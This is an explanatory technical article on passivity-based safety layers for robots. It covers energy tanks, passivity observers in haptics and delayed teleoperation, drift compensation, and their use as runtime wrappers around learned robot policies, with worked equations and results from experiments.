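# Energy tanks and passivity observers as runtime wrappers around learned controllers

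## Energy, ports and passive systems

Energy tanks and passivity observers are control software that tracks the mechanical energy a robot's controller puts into its surroundings, and damps, scales or blocks the controller's commands when that energy exceeds a limit. They come from robotics and from haptics, the engineering of devices that let a person feel forces from a simulated or distant object. Both work from forces and motions at the machine, so neither depends on how the controller arrived at its commands. This makes them candidates for wrapping a learned policy, a map from observations to commands that is usually a neural network and can't be checked line by line. The wrapper runs between the policy and the machine, and passes, changes or blocks commands without looking inside the policy.

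A policy needs such a layer when it is connected to a body, a person or another controller whose dynamics were not part of its training. Truong, Nguyen and Doan (2026), in *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems*, built a tabletop version of this problem in which one policy tilts a board to steer a marble through a maze while a second, trained separately, balances a pendulum mounted on the same board. After 9,741 episodes with the pendulum off, the maze policy was reaching the goal 56.0% of the time. When the experimenters switched the pendulum on, the 25-episode average success rate fell to a low of about 4%. Success recovered after 69 more episodes of training on the coupled machine, which took about 51 minutes, and was 62.1% over the next 58 episodes. The experiment measured success at the maze rather than energy, so the drop may have had nothing to do with energy.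 It does show that a policy's success rate on one mechanical system can be a poor guide to how it will perform on another.

The clearest examples of coupling that actually feeds energy into the loop are much older and involve no learning. In *Impedance and Interaction Control*, Hogan and Buerger (2005) model a robot as a mass $m$ with friction $b$. Its controller pushes in proportion to the position error (gain $K_P$) and to the error accumulated over time (gain $K_I$). On its own, the robot is stable as long as $K_I < bK_P/m$. If it grips an object of mass $m_e$, the condition tightens to $K_I < bK_P/(m+m_e)$, so for any fixed gains, a heavy enough payload makes the robot unstable. With $m = 1$ kg, $b = 2$, $K_P = 100$ and $K_I = 50$, the free robot has a fourfold margin, which a 3 kg payload eliminates. Their other example is a slightly flexible robot with force feedback that is stable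 in free air but oscillates when it touches a sufficiently stiff spring. With their numbers, the oscillation grows more than sevenfold every second. The spring generates no energy, so all the extra energy comes from the motors.

Hogan and Buerger propose controlling how the robot behaves at the point of contact, whatever it is touching. They doubt that it works to treat the object as a disturbance, or as uncertainty in the model, and design for the worst case. Contact forces depend on the robot's own motion and can be as large as any force the robot produces. Robust control usually assumes that the unknown dynamics lie outside the frequencies of interest, and this assumption fails when, for example, two people shake hands.

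### Power, storage and the passivity inequality

A port is a point where two systems exchange energy, described by a pair of variables whose product is power. The pair can be force and velocity or torque and rotational speed in mechanics, or voltage and current in a circuit. If one variable is the input $u$ and the other is the output $y$, then $y^\top u$ is the power flowing into the system, in watts, and a negative value means power is flowing out.

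The other ingredient is a storage function $V(x)$, a non-negative function of the system's state $x$ that plays the part of its stored energy. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, give the standard definition: a system is passive if, for every possible input and every time $t > 0$,

$$V(x(t)) - V(x(0)) \le \int_0^t y^\top(s)\,u(s)\,ds.$$

The inequality means that the stored energy $V$ never rises by more than the energy supplied through the port. Since $V$ cannot be negative, the energy taken out can never exceed the initial store $V(x(0))$ plus the energy put in. The difference between the two sides is energy lost to friction and similar effects. Engineers call it the passivity margin because it can absorb some energy injected from elsewhere.

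The simplest case is a mass $m$ sliding with friction $b$ while a force $F$ pushes it. The input is $F$, the output is the velocity $v$ and the store is the kinetic energy $\tfrac12 mv^2$. Differentiating and using Newton's law gives

$$\dot V = mv\dot v = Fv - bv^2 \le Fv,$$

so the mass is passive. Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2017), in *Energy in Robotics*, simulate this with 1 kg, a friction coefficient of 0.5 N·s/m and a steady push of 0.5 N. The speed approaches 1 m/s, at which point friction eats the full half watt and the store stops growing at half a joule.

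A motor programmed to push in its direction of motion with force $cv$ delivers $cv^2$ watts for as long as it moves. No finite initial store of energy can supply this power indefinitely, so no storage function makes the motor passive.

A robot arm works like the sliding mass, with more bookkeeping. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, split the torques on the arm into those from its motors and those from outside contact. Writing $U$ for potential energy, the equation of motion is

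$$M\ddot q = \tau_c + J^\top F - \nabla U - (C + D)\,\dot q.$$

Here $q$ holds the joint angles, $M$ the inertia, $C$ the centrifugal and Coriolis effects, $D$ the friction and $\tau_c$ the motor torques. $F$ is the outside force on the hand. The matrix $J$ converts joint velocities into the hand's velocity, $\dot x = J\dot q$, and its transpose converts forces on the hand into joint torques. Multiplying through by $\dot q^\top$ turns the equation into a power balance for the total energy $E = \tfrac12 \dot q^\top M\dot q + U$:

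$$\dot E = \tau_c^\top\dot q + F^\top\dot x - \dot q^\top D\dot q.$$

So the arm has two ports. Through the control port $(\tau_c, \dot q)$ it trades energy with its motors, and through the interaction port $(F, \dot x)$ with the world. The bare arm is passive at both. What the designer wants is passivity at the interaction port with the controller running, so that arm and controller together never hand the world more than they stored or received. If the controller has a store $V_c$ of its own, the balance above gives the condition directly:

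$$\dot V_c + \tau_c^\top\dot q \le \dot q^\top D\dot q.$$

Any energy the controller delivers through the motors must come from what it has stored or be small enough for the arm's friction to dissipate.

### Joining two passive systems

The reason to care about this property is that it survives connection. Let system 1 be the robot, with force as input and velocity as output, and system 2 an object in its grip, with velocity as input and force as output. Gripping gives the two the same velocity and equal and opposite forces, so $u_2 = y_1$ and $u_1 = e - y_2$, where $e$ is any further force from outside. If both are passive, then

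$$\begin{aligned}
\dot V_1 + \dot V_2 &\le y_1^\top u_1 + y_2^\top u_2 \\
&= y_1^\top (e - y_2) + y_2^\top y_1 \\
&= y_1^\top e.
\end{aligned}$$

The pair is passive, and its stored energy is the sum of the two systems' stored energies. The argument doesn't use masses, stiffnesses, gains or a model of the object. One can add a third system in the same way, and a fourth. Conversely, every non-passive robot has some passive environment that destabilizes it, and some roboticists conclude from this that robots must be passive.

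The result bounds the total energy, but as Hogan and Buerger note, two passive systems without losses can pass the same energy back and forth indefinitely. It also requires a connection that neither creates nor destroys power. The terms in the second line cancel only if $u_2$ equals $y_1$ at the same instant, so they no longer cancel if a cable or network delays the signal.

### Interaction control, teleoperation and haptics

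Impedance control turns measured motion into force, so the robot behaves like a spring and damper (and in some versions a mass as well). Hogan introduced it in 1985 in *Impedance Control*, arguing that a manipulator coupled to an object cannot be treated as an isolated system and that controlling position or force alone is inadequate. The basic law is $F = -K(x - x_0) - bv$, a virtual spring of stiffness $K$ anchored at a setpoint $x_0$, plus damping. This is the same formula as the proportional-derivative (PD) position controller found in most robots. When $x_0$ is fixed, the controller is passive and its stored energy is $\tfrac12K(x-x_0)^2$. But Folkertsma and Stramigioli point out that a moving setpoint is a second input. If the anchor moves at velocity $v_0$, it feeds power $K(x_0-x)v_0$ into the spring, and from there into the robot. They also show that adding a term for accumulated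 error amounts to letting the anchor creep, which helps explain why the robot with the heavy payload went unstable.

Admittance control turns measured force into motion, the reverse of impedance control. A force sensor feeds a simulated mass, spring and damper, the simulation produces a reference velocity, and a stiff inner controller makes the robot follow it. Keemink, van der Kooij and Stienen (2018), in *Admittance control for physical human–robot interaction*, describe the two methods as having opposite strengths. Admittance control suits heavy, geared machines and renders stiff virtual surfaces easily, but has trouble touching stiff real ones. If the designer makes the virtual mass too small, the robot can become unstable against a hard object or a tensed human arm. Impedance control suits light, low-friction mechanisms but has trouble imitating stiff surfaces.

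In teleoperation, a person moves a handle and a remote robot copies the motion. In the bilateral form, the person also feels the forces on the remote robot. Person, handle, robot and object form a chain of coupled systems, with a communication link in the middle that carries numbers rather than power. Any delay in the link breaks the condition for the two-system proof, so the link can add energy to the chain even when everything at either end is passive.

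Haptic devices replace the remote robot with a simulation. Keemink and colleagues list flight simulators, dental training and rehabilitation among the uses. In these devices, the energy leak comes from sampling. Suppose software renders a virtual wall as a spring of stiffness $K$ and holds each force until the next position reading. In an exaggerated case, a hand moves a distance $d$ into the wall within one sample, while the force is still zero, and moves back out within the next, while the software holds the force at $Kd$. The hand has done no work and receives $Kd^2$. A real spring could have returned at most half that, and only after the hand had done at least as much work compressing it. For a wall of 2,000 N/m and a millimetre of travel, the surplus is 2 millijoules. This is a small amount, but the wall begins to buzz when the contact repeats many times a second.

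### What a policy puts out

Some learned policies output the motor torques $\tau_c$ directly. Others output a velocity or a target position, which an inner controller converts into torque. Zanella and colleagues note that such an inner controller often makes reinforcement learning much more sample-efficient, and that energy accounting works in both cases as long as the final torques are accessible.

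Target positions are now the most common choice, according to *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026). A policy that sets them can add energy even though the inner PD controller is a virtual spring and damper, which is passive on its own, because the policy moves the spring's anchor. If the policy keeps its target 2 cm ahead of the hand, in whatever direction the hand is moving, a spring of 500 N/m pushes the hand with 10 N. At 0.5 m/s that supplies 5 W, less whatever the damper dissipates, for as long as the hand moves. This is another form of the motor with force $cv$. *Tune to Learn* also gives experimental evidence that the policy, not the spring, decides how the robot behaves. A policy trained to hold a pose against random shoves acted stiff through a soft inner controller, and another trained to yield acted soft through a stiff one. The experiments were about learnability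 and did not measure energy, but if the inner gains do not even fix the robot's apparent stiffness, they can hardly be relied on to make it passive.

Velocity outputs have a related weakness. The inner controller applies whatever force is needed to reach the commanded speed, and the network does not directly control that force. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) explains that when something blocks a robot tracking a trajectory, the controller's attempts to reduce the error can build up internal energy, which may grow without bound.

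A policy may also set the stiffness itself. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares such policies with position policies at fixed stiffness. In *PaCo-VLA*, by Cao, Li and You (2026), a vision-language-action model proposes virtual mass, damping and stiffness together. Such a model is a large network that maps camera images and written instructions to robot actions. Stiffening a stretched spring immediately adds energy, $\tfrac12\Delta K\,(x-x_0)^2$. Going from 200 to 1,000 N/m at a stretch of 5 cm adds 1 J. In an experiment in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026), unchecked stiffness changes added a similar amount, about 1.75 J. When the controller enforced passivity, they added roughly 0.016 J, much of it attributable to sensor noise. Large models add a timing problem, since they emit actions slowly and in chunks. Cao and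 colleagues are concerned that a stale chunk may persist after the contact has changed, which is the same problem as the virtual wall's held force, on a longer timescale.

Ordinary training does not encourage passivity. Behaviour cloning scores a network on how closely it matches demonstrated actions, and reinforcement learning scores it on reward, usually for completing the task. Adding a penalty for energy use would probably lower the average over the training situations, but the passivity inequality has to hold for every input and every length of time, including contacts nobody simulated. Passivity is even harder to ensure when the policy uses a camera, because the same motion at the port can produce different forces depending on what is in view. Some tasks also need an active controller. Walking, as Califano and colleagues note, requires a continuous injection of energy, so a policy that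 learned to walk succeeded partly by not being passive.

### Proof in advance or enforcement at runtime

Passivity can be imposed in two places, and the traditional one is the controller's design. Engineers build the controller from virtual springs, dampers and similar parts, and prove the passivity inequality before the robot moves. This approach can accommodate some learning. *Rapid Mismatch Estimation via Neural Network Informed Variational Inference* (2025) uses a controller in which a velocity field, trained or written by hand, supplies the desired motion, and suitably aligned damping tracks it with a proof of passivity. The proof depends on that structure and does not carry over to an arbitrary network that is already trained.

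Runtime enforcement does not change the network. Software measures the energy crossing a port and intervenes when the running total violates the energy limit. A passivity observer switches on a damper, while an energy tank makes each command draw on a finite store of energy. Folkertsma and Stramigioli stress that the tank needs no model of the robot and can wrap any controller. The tank limits energy, which is not the same as limiting how hard the robot can hit someone.

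## Passivity observers and the damping they trigger

The held force of a virtual wall creates energy even when a hand presses slowly. Take a wall of stiffness $K = 10{,}000$ N/m, a hand moving at $v = 0.1$ m/s and a reading every $T = 1$ ms. The hand moves $d = vT = 0.1$ mm between readings, so pressing to a depth of $X = 5$ mm takes $N = 50$ steps. On the way in, the force during each step is the one computed at its start, when the spring was less compressed. The hand therefore does slightly too little work:

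$$W_{\text{in}} = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} K(kd)\,d = \tfrac12 Kd^2N(N-1) = 122.5 \text{ mJ}.$$

On the way out, the force at the start of each step is slightly too large for the rest of it, and the hand gets back

$$W_{\text{out}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} K(kd)\,d = \tfrac12 Kd^2N(N+1) = 127.5 \text{ mJ}.$$

A real spring would have stored $\tfrac12KX^2 = 125$ mJ and returned the same amount. The held spring returns 5 mJ more than it received. In general the surplus is $Kd^2N = KvTX$, so it grows with stiffness, speed, sampling period and depth.

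A damper with a negative coefficient of $-KT/2$, here $-5$ N·s/m, would supply the same surplus because it pushes with the motion instead of against it. If friction in the device and the hand exceeds 5 N·s/m, it absorbs the surplus and the wall feels solid. With less friction, the hand can gain energy from each contact, and the wall buzzes. Designers can add enough fixed damping for the worst case, but then the user feels it all the time.

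### Adding up the energy and removing the deficit

Hannaford and Ryu (2006), in *Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Interfaces*, a patent filed in 2001, describe an alternative: measure the surplus while the device runs, and remove only that. In each cycle $n$ the software reads the velocity $v(n)$ and computes the force $f(n)$ that the virtual object should exert against the hand. It then updates a running sum, the passivity observer:

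$$E(n) = E(n-1) + \left[f(n)v(n) + \alpha(n-1)v(n-1)^2\right]T.$$

The first term in the brackets is the power flowing from the hand into the virtual object. The second is the power that the damper removed in the previous cycle. As long as $E$ is zero or positive, the object has absorbed at least as much energy as it has given out, and the software leaves the force alone. A negative $E$ is a deficit, and it switches on the passivity controller, a damper with coefficient

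$$\alpha(n) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{E(n)}{T\,v(n)^2} & \text{if } E(n) < 0,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The motor then applies $f(n) + \alpha(n)v(n)$. A damper of strength $\alpha$ dissipates $\alpha v^2T$ in one cycle. With this choice of $\alpha$, that equals $-E(n)$, so the deficit is gone by the end of the cycle. The proof of passivity is little more than this algebra and doesn't involve the equations of the virtual object.

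This is the series form, for devices that measure motion and apply force. Admittance-controlled devices need the parallel form, which leaves the force unchanged and sets the velocity to $v + \beta f$, with $\beta = -E/(Tf^2)$. A designer who knows how much energy the hand and the mechanism will dissipate can set the trigger that far below zero. Hannaford and Ryu thought that modelling this outside friction would help little, and that the method works well without estimating any parameters.

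Their formula treats force and velocity as constant during a cycle, which they justify by sampling much faster than the system's own dynamics. The held spring shows what this assumption can hide. Software usually estimates velocity from the last two positions, so the observer multiplies the new force by a displacement that has already ended, during which the motor was still applying the old force. For the 5 mm press and release, the observer would finish at +5 mJ, as if the wall had absorbed energy, when in fact the wall had released 5 mJ. Ryu and Kim (2005), in *Time Domain Passivity Approach for Soft and Deformable Environments*, mention that later work relaxed the assumption. The sum becomes correct if it pairs each displacement with the force that the motor held during it:

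$$E(n) = E(n-1) + f_{\text{out}}(n-1)\,\left[x(n) - x(n-1)\right],$$

where $f_{\text{out}}$ includes any damping. This is the exact work done by a held force, apart from measurement error. For the example it ends at −5 mJ, and it turns negative only when the hand is within a millimetre of the surface, because until then the wall is returning energy that the hand really did put in.

Even with better energy accounting, the damper still acts during the next cycle, at a speed that isn't known when its force is set. If the hand slows to half its speed, the damper removes half the deficit and the rest carries over. If the hand reverses, the held damping force briefly pushes along with the motion and adds energy. So in a sampled system, the passivity guarantee holds only to within an error of about one cycle, which the next cycles must correct.

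### Tests with virtual walls

Hannaford and Ryu tested the method on Excalibur, a three-axis device whose handle can push with up to 200 N. The simulation of Lego-like blocks ran at 1,000 cycles a second. An operator moved the handle into a virtual surface with a stiffness of 90 kN/m at about 200 mm/s. With the damper off, the handle kept bouncing, and the observer's energy sum fell further with each contact. With the damper on, contact settled after about six bounces. The damper first acted on the fourth bounce, with less than 40 N, and capping its force at 20 N barely changed the result. Hannaford and Ryu had set the trigger below zero because they assumed that the hand and the device together provided 35 N·s/m of damping.

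Observers placed at several points in the system showed that most of the surplus energy came from software that compensated for the mechanism's friction, not from the wall. Friction compensation pushes in the direction of motion, so it is similar to the motor with force $cv$. The damper had controlled the energy without anyone first identifying its source, which is the property that matters for a wrapper around a neural policy.

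They also imitated a slow simulation by updating the force only every 15 ms, with a stiffness of 30 kN/m. Holding the force between updates is equivalent to adding a negative damper of at least 225 N·s/m, and the test added another 15 ms of delay. Without the damping triggered by the observer, force pulses reached 200 N. With it, contact settled within a single bounce, and the force then tapered off over about a second. The observer's one-cycle timing error mattered little here because the lag was many cycles long. The journal version, *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces* by Ryu and Hannaford, reports stable operation at stiffnesses above 100 N/mm or delays of 15 ms.

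These were individual runs with one operator, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does. *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems* (Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues, 2002) extended the tests to three laboratories. At Korea University, a two-joint arm fell under gravity onto a virtual wall with a stiffness of 45 kN/m. This was an extreme case because nobody was holding the arm to absorb energy. Without the damper, the tip bounced about 10 mm after the first contact and kept oscillating. With the observer working in the tip's coordinates, the largest bounce was 2 mm. The arm also settled when each joint had its own observer and damper.

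### Jolts and chatter at low speed

The formula for $\alpha$ divides by the square of the velocity, so the extra force is

$$\alpha v = \frac{-E}{Tv}.$$

A damper removes energy only by resisting motion, so the slower the hand moves, the more force the damper needs to remove a given amount of energy in one cycle. Suppose the observer finds a deficit of 2 mJ with a 1 ms cycle. Removing it in one cycle takes 20 N at 0.1 m/s and 200 N, the most Excalibur can deliver, at 0.01 m/s. At a standstill, no finite force can remove it. Hannaford and Ryu encountered this problem in a simulation of the slow wall, where the damper produced about 350 N on the first bounce.

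Position sensors make this worse. Excalibur's encoders had a resolution of 0.008 mm, so at 1,000 readings a second, measured velocity came in steps of 8 mm/s. A hand moving steadily at 10 mm/s therefore registers as 8 mm/s in some cycles and 16 mm/s in others. For the same 2 mJ deficit, the damper would command 250 N at the lower reading and 125 N at the higher one. The user feels this variation as chatter. On Excalibur, each peak in the damper's output nearly coincided with a burst of velocity noise, even when the damper should have been off.

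Smoothing the velocity worked poorly. A filter with a cutoff of 17 Hz removed the noise, but its delay made the contact very unstable, and a compromise at 97 Hz still left a lot of vibration. A threshold that sets small velocity readings to zero worked better. It reduced the noise considerably, but an observer that uses the same thresholded velocity leaves energy exchanged during slow motion out of its sum.

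Engineers can also cap either the force or the damping coefficient. Any part of the energy deficit that the damper can't dissipate in one cycle then carries over to later cycles, so the system may be active until the damper has dissipated the rest. A cap makes it impossible to strictly guarantee passivity at low speed, and this applies to every real motor because its output is limited.

In *Experimental Studies on Improving Safety in Haptic and Teleoperation Systems* (2009), Ware, Ye and colleagues checked power at each moment instead of summing energy. They objected that an energy total causes a sudden jolt when it turns negative, and that a reset or lost data corrupts it. Their observer computes $P = fv - dE_s/dt$, where $E_s$ is the energy that a model predicts the far side is storing. When $P$ is negative, the damper adds a force of $-P/v$. Without the storage term, this correction would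 be no larger than the force it cancels.

Ware and colleagues tried the damper on a motorized steering wheel linked to a simulated mass and wall, with delays of 0.2 s in each direction. Contact with a wall of stiffness 1,000 N/m abruptly threw the wheel back without the damper, but caused only a small reaction and then steady contact with it. The damper needs a model of the wall. When they moved the modelled wall up to 10 cm from its actual position in the simulation, the total position error was still smaller than without the damper in every case. But the wall was simple, and nobody has an equally good model of everything a general-purpose robot might touch.

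### Credit from earlier contact

A running sum can also have the opposite problem of being too permissive. If the virtual object absorbs a lot of energy, the observer builds up a large positive balance, and the damper won't act until the system has used it. Suppose a person drags a robot against 10 N of virtual damping at 0.1 m/s for a minute. The observer's balance is then 60 J, enough to accelerate a 10 kg arm to about 3.5 m/s before the sum reaches zero. This is consistent with passivity, but most people don't want it from a safety layer.

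The credit can also delay damping within a single contact. In a second series at 90 kN/m, Hannaford and colleagues found that contact took 13 bounces to stabilize because the damper did not act during the first eight. They added a rule that resets the sum to zero when the force stays below 0.2 N for 10 ms, which indicates that the handle is moving freely. The damper then started about 200 ms sooner, and the contact settled after eight bounces.

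The rule is sensitive to its settings. With a force threshold ten thousand times smaller, free motion felt sluggish because the sum reset continuously and the damper never switched off. With a threshold of 20 N and a wait of 100 ms, the sum never reset. At 20 N and 1 ms, it reset too often, and contact was no faster. Hannaford and colleagues warn that the rule may not suit every virtual environment.

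A badly timed reset can make the damper resist legitimate motion. If the sum resets when the 10,000 N/m spring is fully compressed, the observer will count all 127.5 mJ that the spring returns as newly created energy, although the surplus is only 5 mJ. Discarding credit can't by itself let more energy out, but a reset can also erase a deficit that a capped damper has yet to remove, which does let energy escape.

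A sliding window does the same job without detecting free motion. Chua and Okamura (2021), in *Characterization of Real-time Haptic Feedback from Multimodal Neural Network-based Force Estimates*, count only the last 10 samples, or 10 ms, so that the damper reacts quickly. They found this very conservative because it applied damping whenever the material was unloading. A spring stores energy during the press, but a 10 ms window in the middle of the release contains only the energy coming out, so the window continuously repeats the error of a reset at full compression.

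### Teleoperation and delayed links

In bilateral teleoperation the controller between the two machines has two ports, one at the handle and one at the remote robot. The observer adds the power at both:

$$E(n) = E(n-1) + \left[f_hv_h + f_rv_r\right]T,$$

where the subscripts stand for handle and robot, and positive power again flows into the controller. A damper at either port could in principle remove a deficit, but if the machine at that port is standing still, the damper can do nothing. Hannaford and colleagues therefore put a damper at each port and activate it where energy is coming out. If energy leaves through both, they divide the deficit between them.

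They used this at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology to press a remote two-joint robot against a steel wall with a stiffness of at least 150 kN/m. At 23 mm/s the contact was stable without added damping. At 120 mm/s it oscillated, and the dampers settled it in about seven bounces. The dampers also stabilized a slide along a diagonal wall at 30 mm/s, but their output was noise-like, as it is at low speeds.

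A delayed link needs a different calculation, since neither end knows what is happening at the other end now. Coelho, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation of a Redundant Aerial Manipulator*, give the usual solution, which they apply to a simulated arm on a flying base with round-trip delays of up to 300 ms. Each end keeps two separate totals, one for all the energy that has ever entered the link there and one for all the energy that has left. Neither total can decrease. With a delay of $\delta_f$ cycles towards the robot and $\delta_b$ back, the two conditions are

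$$\begin{aligned}
E^{r}_{\text{out}}(n) &\le E^{h}_{\text{in}}(n-\delta_f), \\
E^{h}_{\text{out}}(n) &\le E^{r}_{\text{in}}(n-\delta_b).
\end{aligned}$$

The robot's end compares the energy it has released with the most recent total to arrive from the handle, and the handle's end does the reverse. Because an old value of $E_{\text{in}}$ is never larger than the current one, adding the two inequalities shows that the link as a whole has released no more than it has received. The argument holds even when the delay varies, and it doesn't require an estimate of the delay's length. These checks are stricter than passivity requires, because spare energy in one direction can't offset a deficit in the other.

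When a condition fails, the damper at the handle changes the force the operator feels, and the damper at the robot changes the velocity command.

### Position drift

The remote robot usually reconstructs the operator's position by adding up the velocities it receives, so any velocity the damper removes leaves a permanent position error. The parallel damper removes $-E/(Tf)$ of velocity for one cycle of length $T$, which produces an error of $-E/f$. Removing 2 mJ produces an error of 0.2 mm at a contact force of 10 N and 2 mm at 1 N. These errors accumulate quickly in a contact that needs correction every few cycles.

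Coelho, Singh and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Smoother Position-Drift Compensation for Time Domain Passivity Approach based Teleoperation*, using two single-axis devices and a round-trip delay of 200 ms. An operator moved the handle back and forth while the remote device repeatedly hit a hard wall. With the standard dampers, the system stayed passive, but the offset grew until the remote device barely moved, which left the system nearly useless for the task. Each contact came earlier than the last, and the operator had to push harder.

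The remedy is to add the missing motion back whenever the energy condition has some slack, called a passivity gap. Two earlier compensators accumulated a correction while the damper was active and released it all at once when a gap appeared, often just as the operator left the wall. Coelho and colleagues warn that the resulting spike in force could damage the hardware or injure the operator.

Their own compensator changes the command to correct only a fraction of the position drift in each cycle, one fortieth in the experiments. The damper still checks the modified command, so the compensator cannot break passivity. At 200 ms, the compensator removed the drift with forces in the normal range. At 500 ms, the damper was active almost all the time, so gaps were rare and the operator had to add small extra movements to create them. Some force spikes also returned.

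*Multi-DoF Time Domain Passivity Approach Based Drift Compensation for Telemanipulation* (Coelho, Ott and colleagues, 2019) extends the compensator to several axes and makes the trade-off explicit. During a gap, each cycle multiplies the remaining drift by $1-k$, where $k$ is the gain, so the drift shrinks for any $k$ between 0 and 2. A gain of 1 removes all the drift in one cycle, which explains the force spikes. In a test with two three-axis haptic devices and 200 ms of delay, the compensator eliminated the drift on two axes but left an offset on the third, where too few gaps appeared. In a simulation with 700 ms of delay, it removed the drift in both position and orientation.

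If a policy outputs velocities or target positions, this kind of drift would leave the robot away from where the commands alone would have put it. A policy with a camera or joint sensors may compensate for the drift, but its corrections will require more energy and can trigger the damper again.

### Free motion and soft contact

The observer can also trigger damping when nothing is wrong. Ryu and Kim moved a handle while the remote robot followed in empty space. The robot tracked well and remained stable, but the observer's sum kept falling. The position controller was supplying energy to move the robot, and the robot's friction and inertia absorbed it. The operator had put in almost nothing, so the controller appeared in the observer's sum as a steady source of energy. If the damper had been active, it would have removed the energy that moved the robot.

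A soft sponge gave a similar result. Contact was stable with the dampers off, even after the observer had gone negative. When Ryu and Kim switched them on, the dampers acted at both ends and distorted the force at the handle so much that the sponge no longer felt like a sponge. An earlier workaround ran the observer only when a force sensor detected contact, but it did not help with the sponge, and Ryu and Kim considered its threshold too dependent on the system.

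They solved both problems by moving one of the measuring points. A force sensor between the robot and the object measures $f_e$, so the observer can leave out the energy that the robot uses to move itself. The requirement becomes

$$\sum f_hv_h\,T \;\ge\; \sum f_ev_e\,T,$$

which keeps the energy at the handle at or above a reference, the energy that the robot is exchanging with the object. Ryu and Kim call this reference energy following. Since software can't alter the actual contact force or velocity, only the damper at the handle remains. In the same free-motion and sponge tests, it now made only small corrections, though Ryu and Kim show their size only in plots. The new condition no longer covers what happens inside the remote robot, and they point out that its position controller must be stable in its own right.

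The same problem arises with any robot that drives itself. Energy has to flow out through the control port $(\tau_c, \dot q)$ just to overcome joint friction, so an observer there that requires a non-negative energy sum will eventually stop the robot mid-motion. To avoid this, the observer has to be placed at the interaction port, account for the energy the arm loses to friction, or allow some energy in advance. An energy tank does the last of these.

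### Observers alongside neural networks

Chua and Okamura used their sliding window in an experiment that placed an observer and damper around a neural network, mainly to measure how unstable the network made the loop. Surgical robots generally have no force sensor at the instrument tip, so a network has to estimate the contact force before the surgeon can feel it. Chua and Okamura trained three networks on about 49,000 examples of a surgical research robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, handling silicone tissue. One network used camera images, another used the robot's positions, velocities and torques, and the third used both.

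To make the trials comparable, the researchers replaced the surgeon with a simulated 0.75 kg hand that had its own stiffness and damping. The hand pulled and pressed real silicone through the robot while the force estimated by the network pushed back on it. The researchers write that the robot's complex dynamics and the black-box networks made standard stability analysis intractable. They instead recorded how much force the damper applied while the hand was meant to hold still, with the damping coefficient capped at 250 N·s/m. They excluded periods of movement because the window reacts to ordinary unloading.

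The two networks that used the robot's state gave more realistic forces but oscillated strongly when the hand moved sideways. The image-only network was stable in every direction but made the tissue feel much too soft. In the worst direction, its forces corresponded to a stiffness of 88 N/m, compared with 314 N/m from the force sensor. A person then operated the robot with the image-only network for 52 seconds and reported no unpleasant oscillation.

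The update rate doesn't explain the difference, because the state network, which oscillated, ran at 500 Hz, while the image network ran at only 60 Hz. By the held-spring formula, a stiffness of 200 N/m at 60 Hz is equivalent to a negative damper of only about 1.7 N·s/m, and the simulated hand had 6.45 N·s/m of real damping. A network's accuracy on recorded data is therefore a poor guide to whether it will feed energy into a loop that it is part of. The observer could detect the problem from force and velocity alone. But these networks estimated forces rather than choosing actions, and a damper that is useful for measurement may still be too intrusive to leave on during a task.

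Engineers still use the original method. *Trading Transparency for Stability* (November 2026) applies it on the operator's side of a system for opening the doors of furniture that isn't fixed to a wall. The damper acts only when the sum falls below a small negative threshold, so tiny deficits don't trigger it. The proof of passivity is meant for delayed links, but the experiments ran over a local connection and did not test it. *LocoPilot* (2026), which collects demonstrations for training robot policies, also protects only the operator's port, but with an energy tank. Commands reach the robot unmodified, so they match those it will receive when the policy controls it.

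*Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a more demanding use. A robot arm on a wheeled base assembles part of a lander mock-up in an indoor imitation of the lunar surface, using skills that were each learned from five demonstrations. If a skill fails, an operator about 760 km away takes over with a force-feedback handle. The connection has a median round trip of 21 ms, which the software increases to 3 seconds by adding delay. Observers at both ends track the energy entering and leaving the link. One damper changes the force at the handle, and the other changes the velocity command before it reaches the robot's impedance controller.

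The dampers protect the link, not the learned skills, so this setup is a fallback for a policy rather than a wrapper around one. Dinc and colleagues do not measure the passivity layer separately, so it is unclear how much motion and force it removes at a delay six times longer than the one at which passivity gaps became rare in the single-axis tests. They report that task completion got worse as the delay increased, and that operators had to move slowly to avoid failing the task or damaging the surroundings.

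## Energy tanks

An energy tank is a number from which the control software subtracts the work each command does on the robot. The number starts positive, so the controller can inject some energy before it has absorbed any. While the number stays above a small threshold, commands reach the motors unchanged. Below the threshold, the software blocks commands that would inject more energy.

### The tank and its link to the robot

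Formally, the tank is a system with a single state variable $x_t$, an input $u_t$ and an output $y_t$:

$$\dot x_t = u_t, \qquad y_t = x_t, \qquad V_t = \tfrac12 x_t^2.$$

The stored energy $V_t$ changes at the rate $x_t\dot x_t = y_tu_t$, so $(u_t, y_t)$ is a port, and the tank has no losses of its own. Let $w$ be the torques that the policy requests. Califano and colleagues and Zanella and colleagues both connect the tank to the robot's control port like this:

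$$\begin{pmatrix} \tau_c \\ u_t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & w/x_t \\ -w^\top/x_t & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \dot q \\ y_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $y_t = x_t$, the first row reduces to $\tau_c = w$, and the robot gets exactly the torques that the policy requested. The second row gives $u_t = -w^\top\dot q/x_t$, and therefore

$$\dot V_t = y_tu_t = -w^\top\dot q.$$

The tank supplies all the power that the motors deliver to the robot. When a command brakes the robot, $w^\top\dot q$ is negative and the tank fills. The matrix is skew-symmetric (its transpose is its negative), so the connection it describes neither creates nor destroys power.

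The passivity proof adds the tank to the arm's power balance:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot E + \dot V_t &= \tau_c^\top\dot q + F^\top\dot x - \dot q^\top D\dot q + \dot V_t \\
&= w^\top\dot q + F^\top\dot x - \dot q^\top D\dot q - w^\top\dot q \\
&= F^\top\dot x - \dot q^\top D\dot q \\
&\le F^\top\dot x.
\end{aligned}$$

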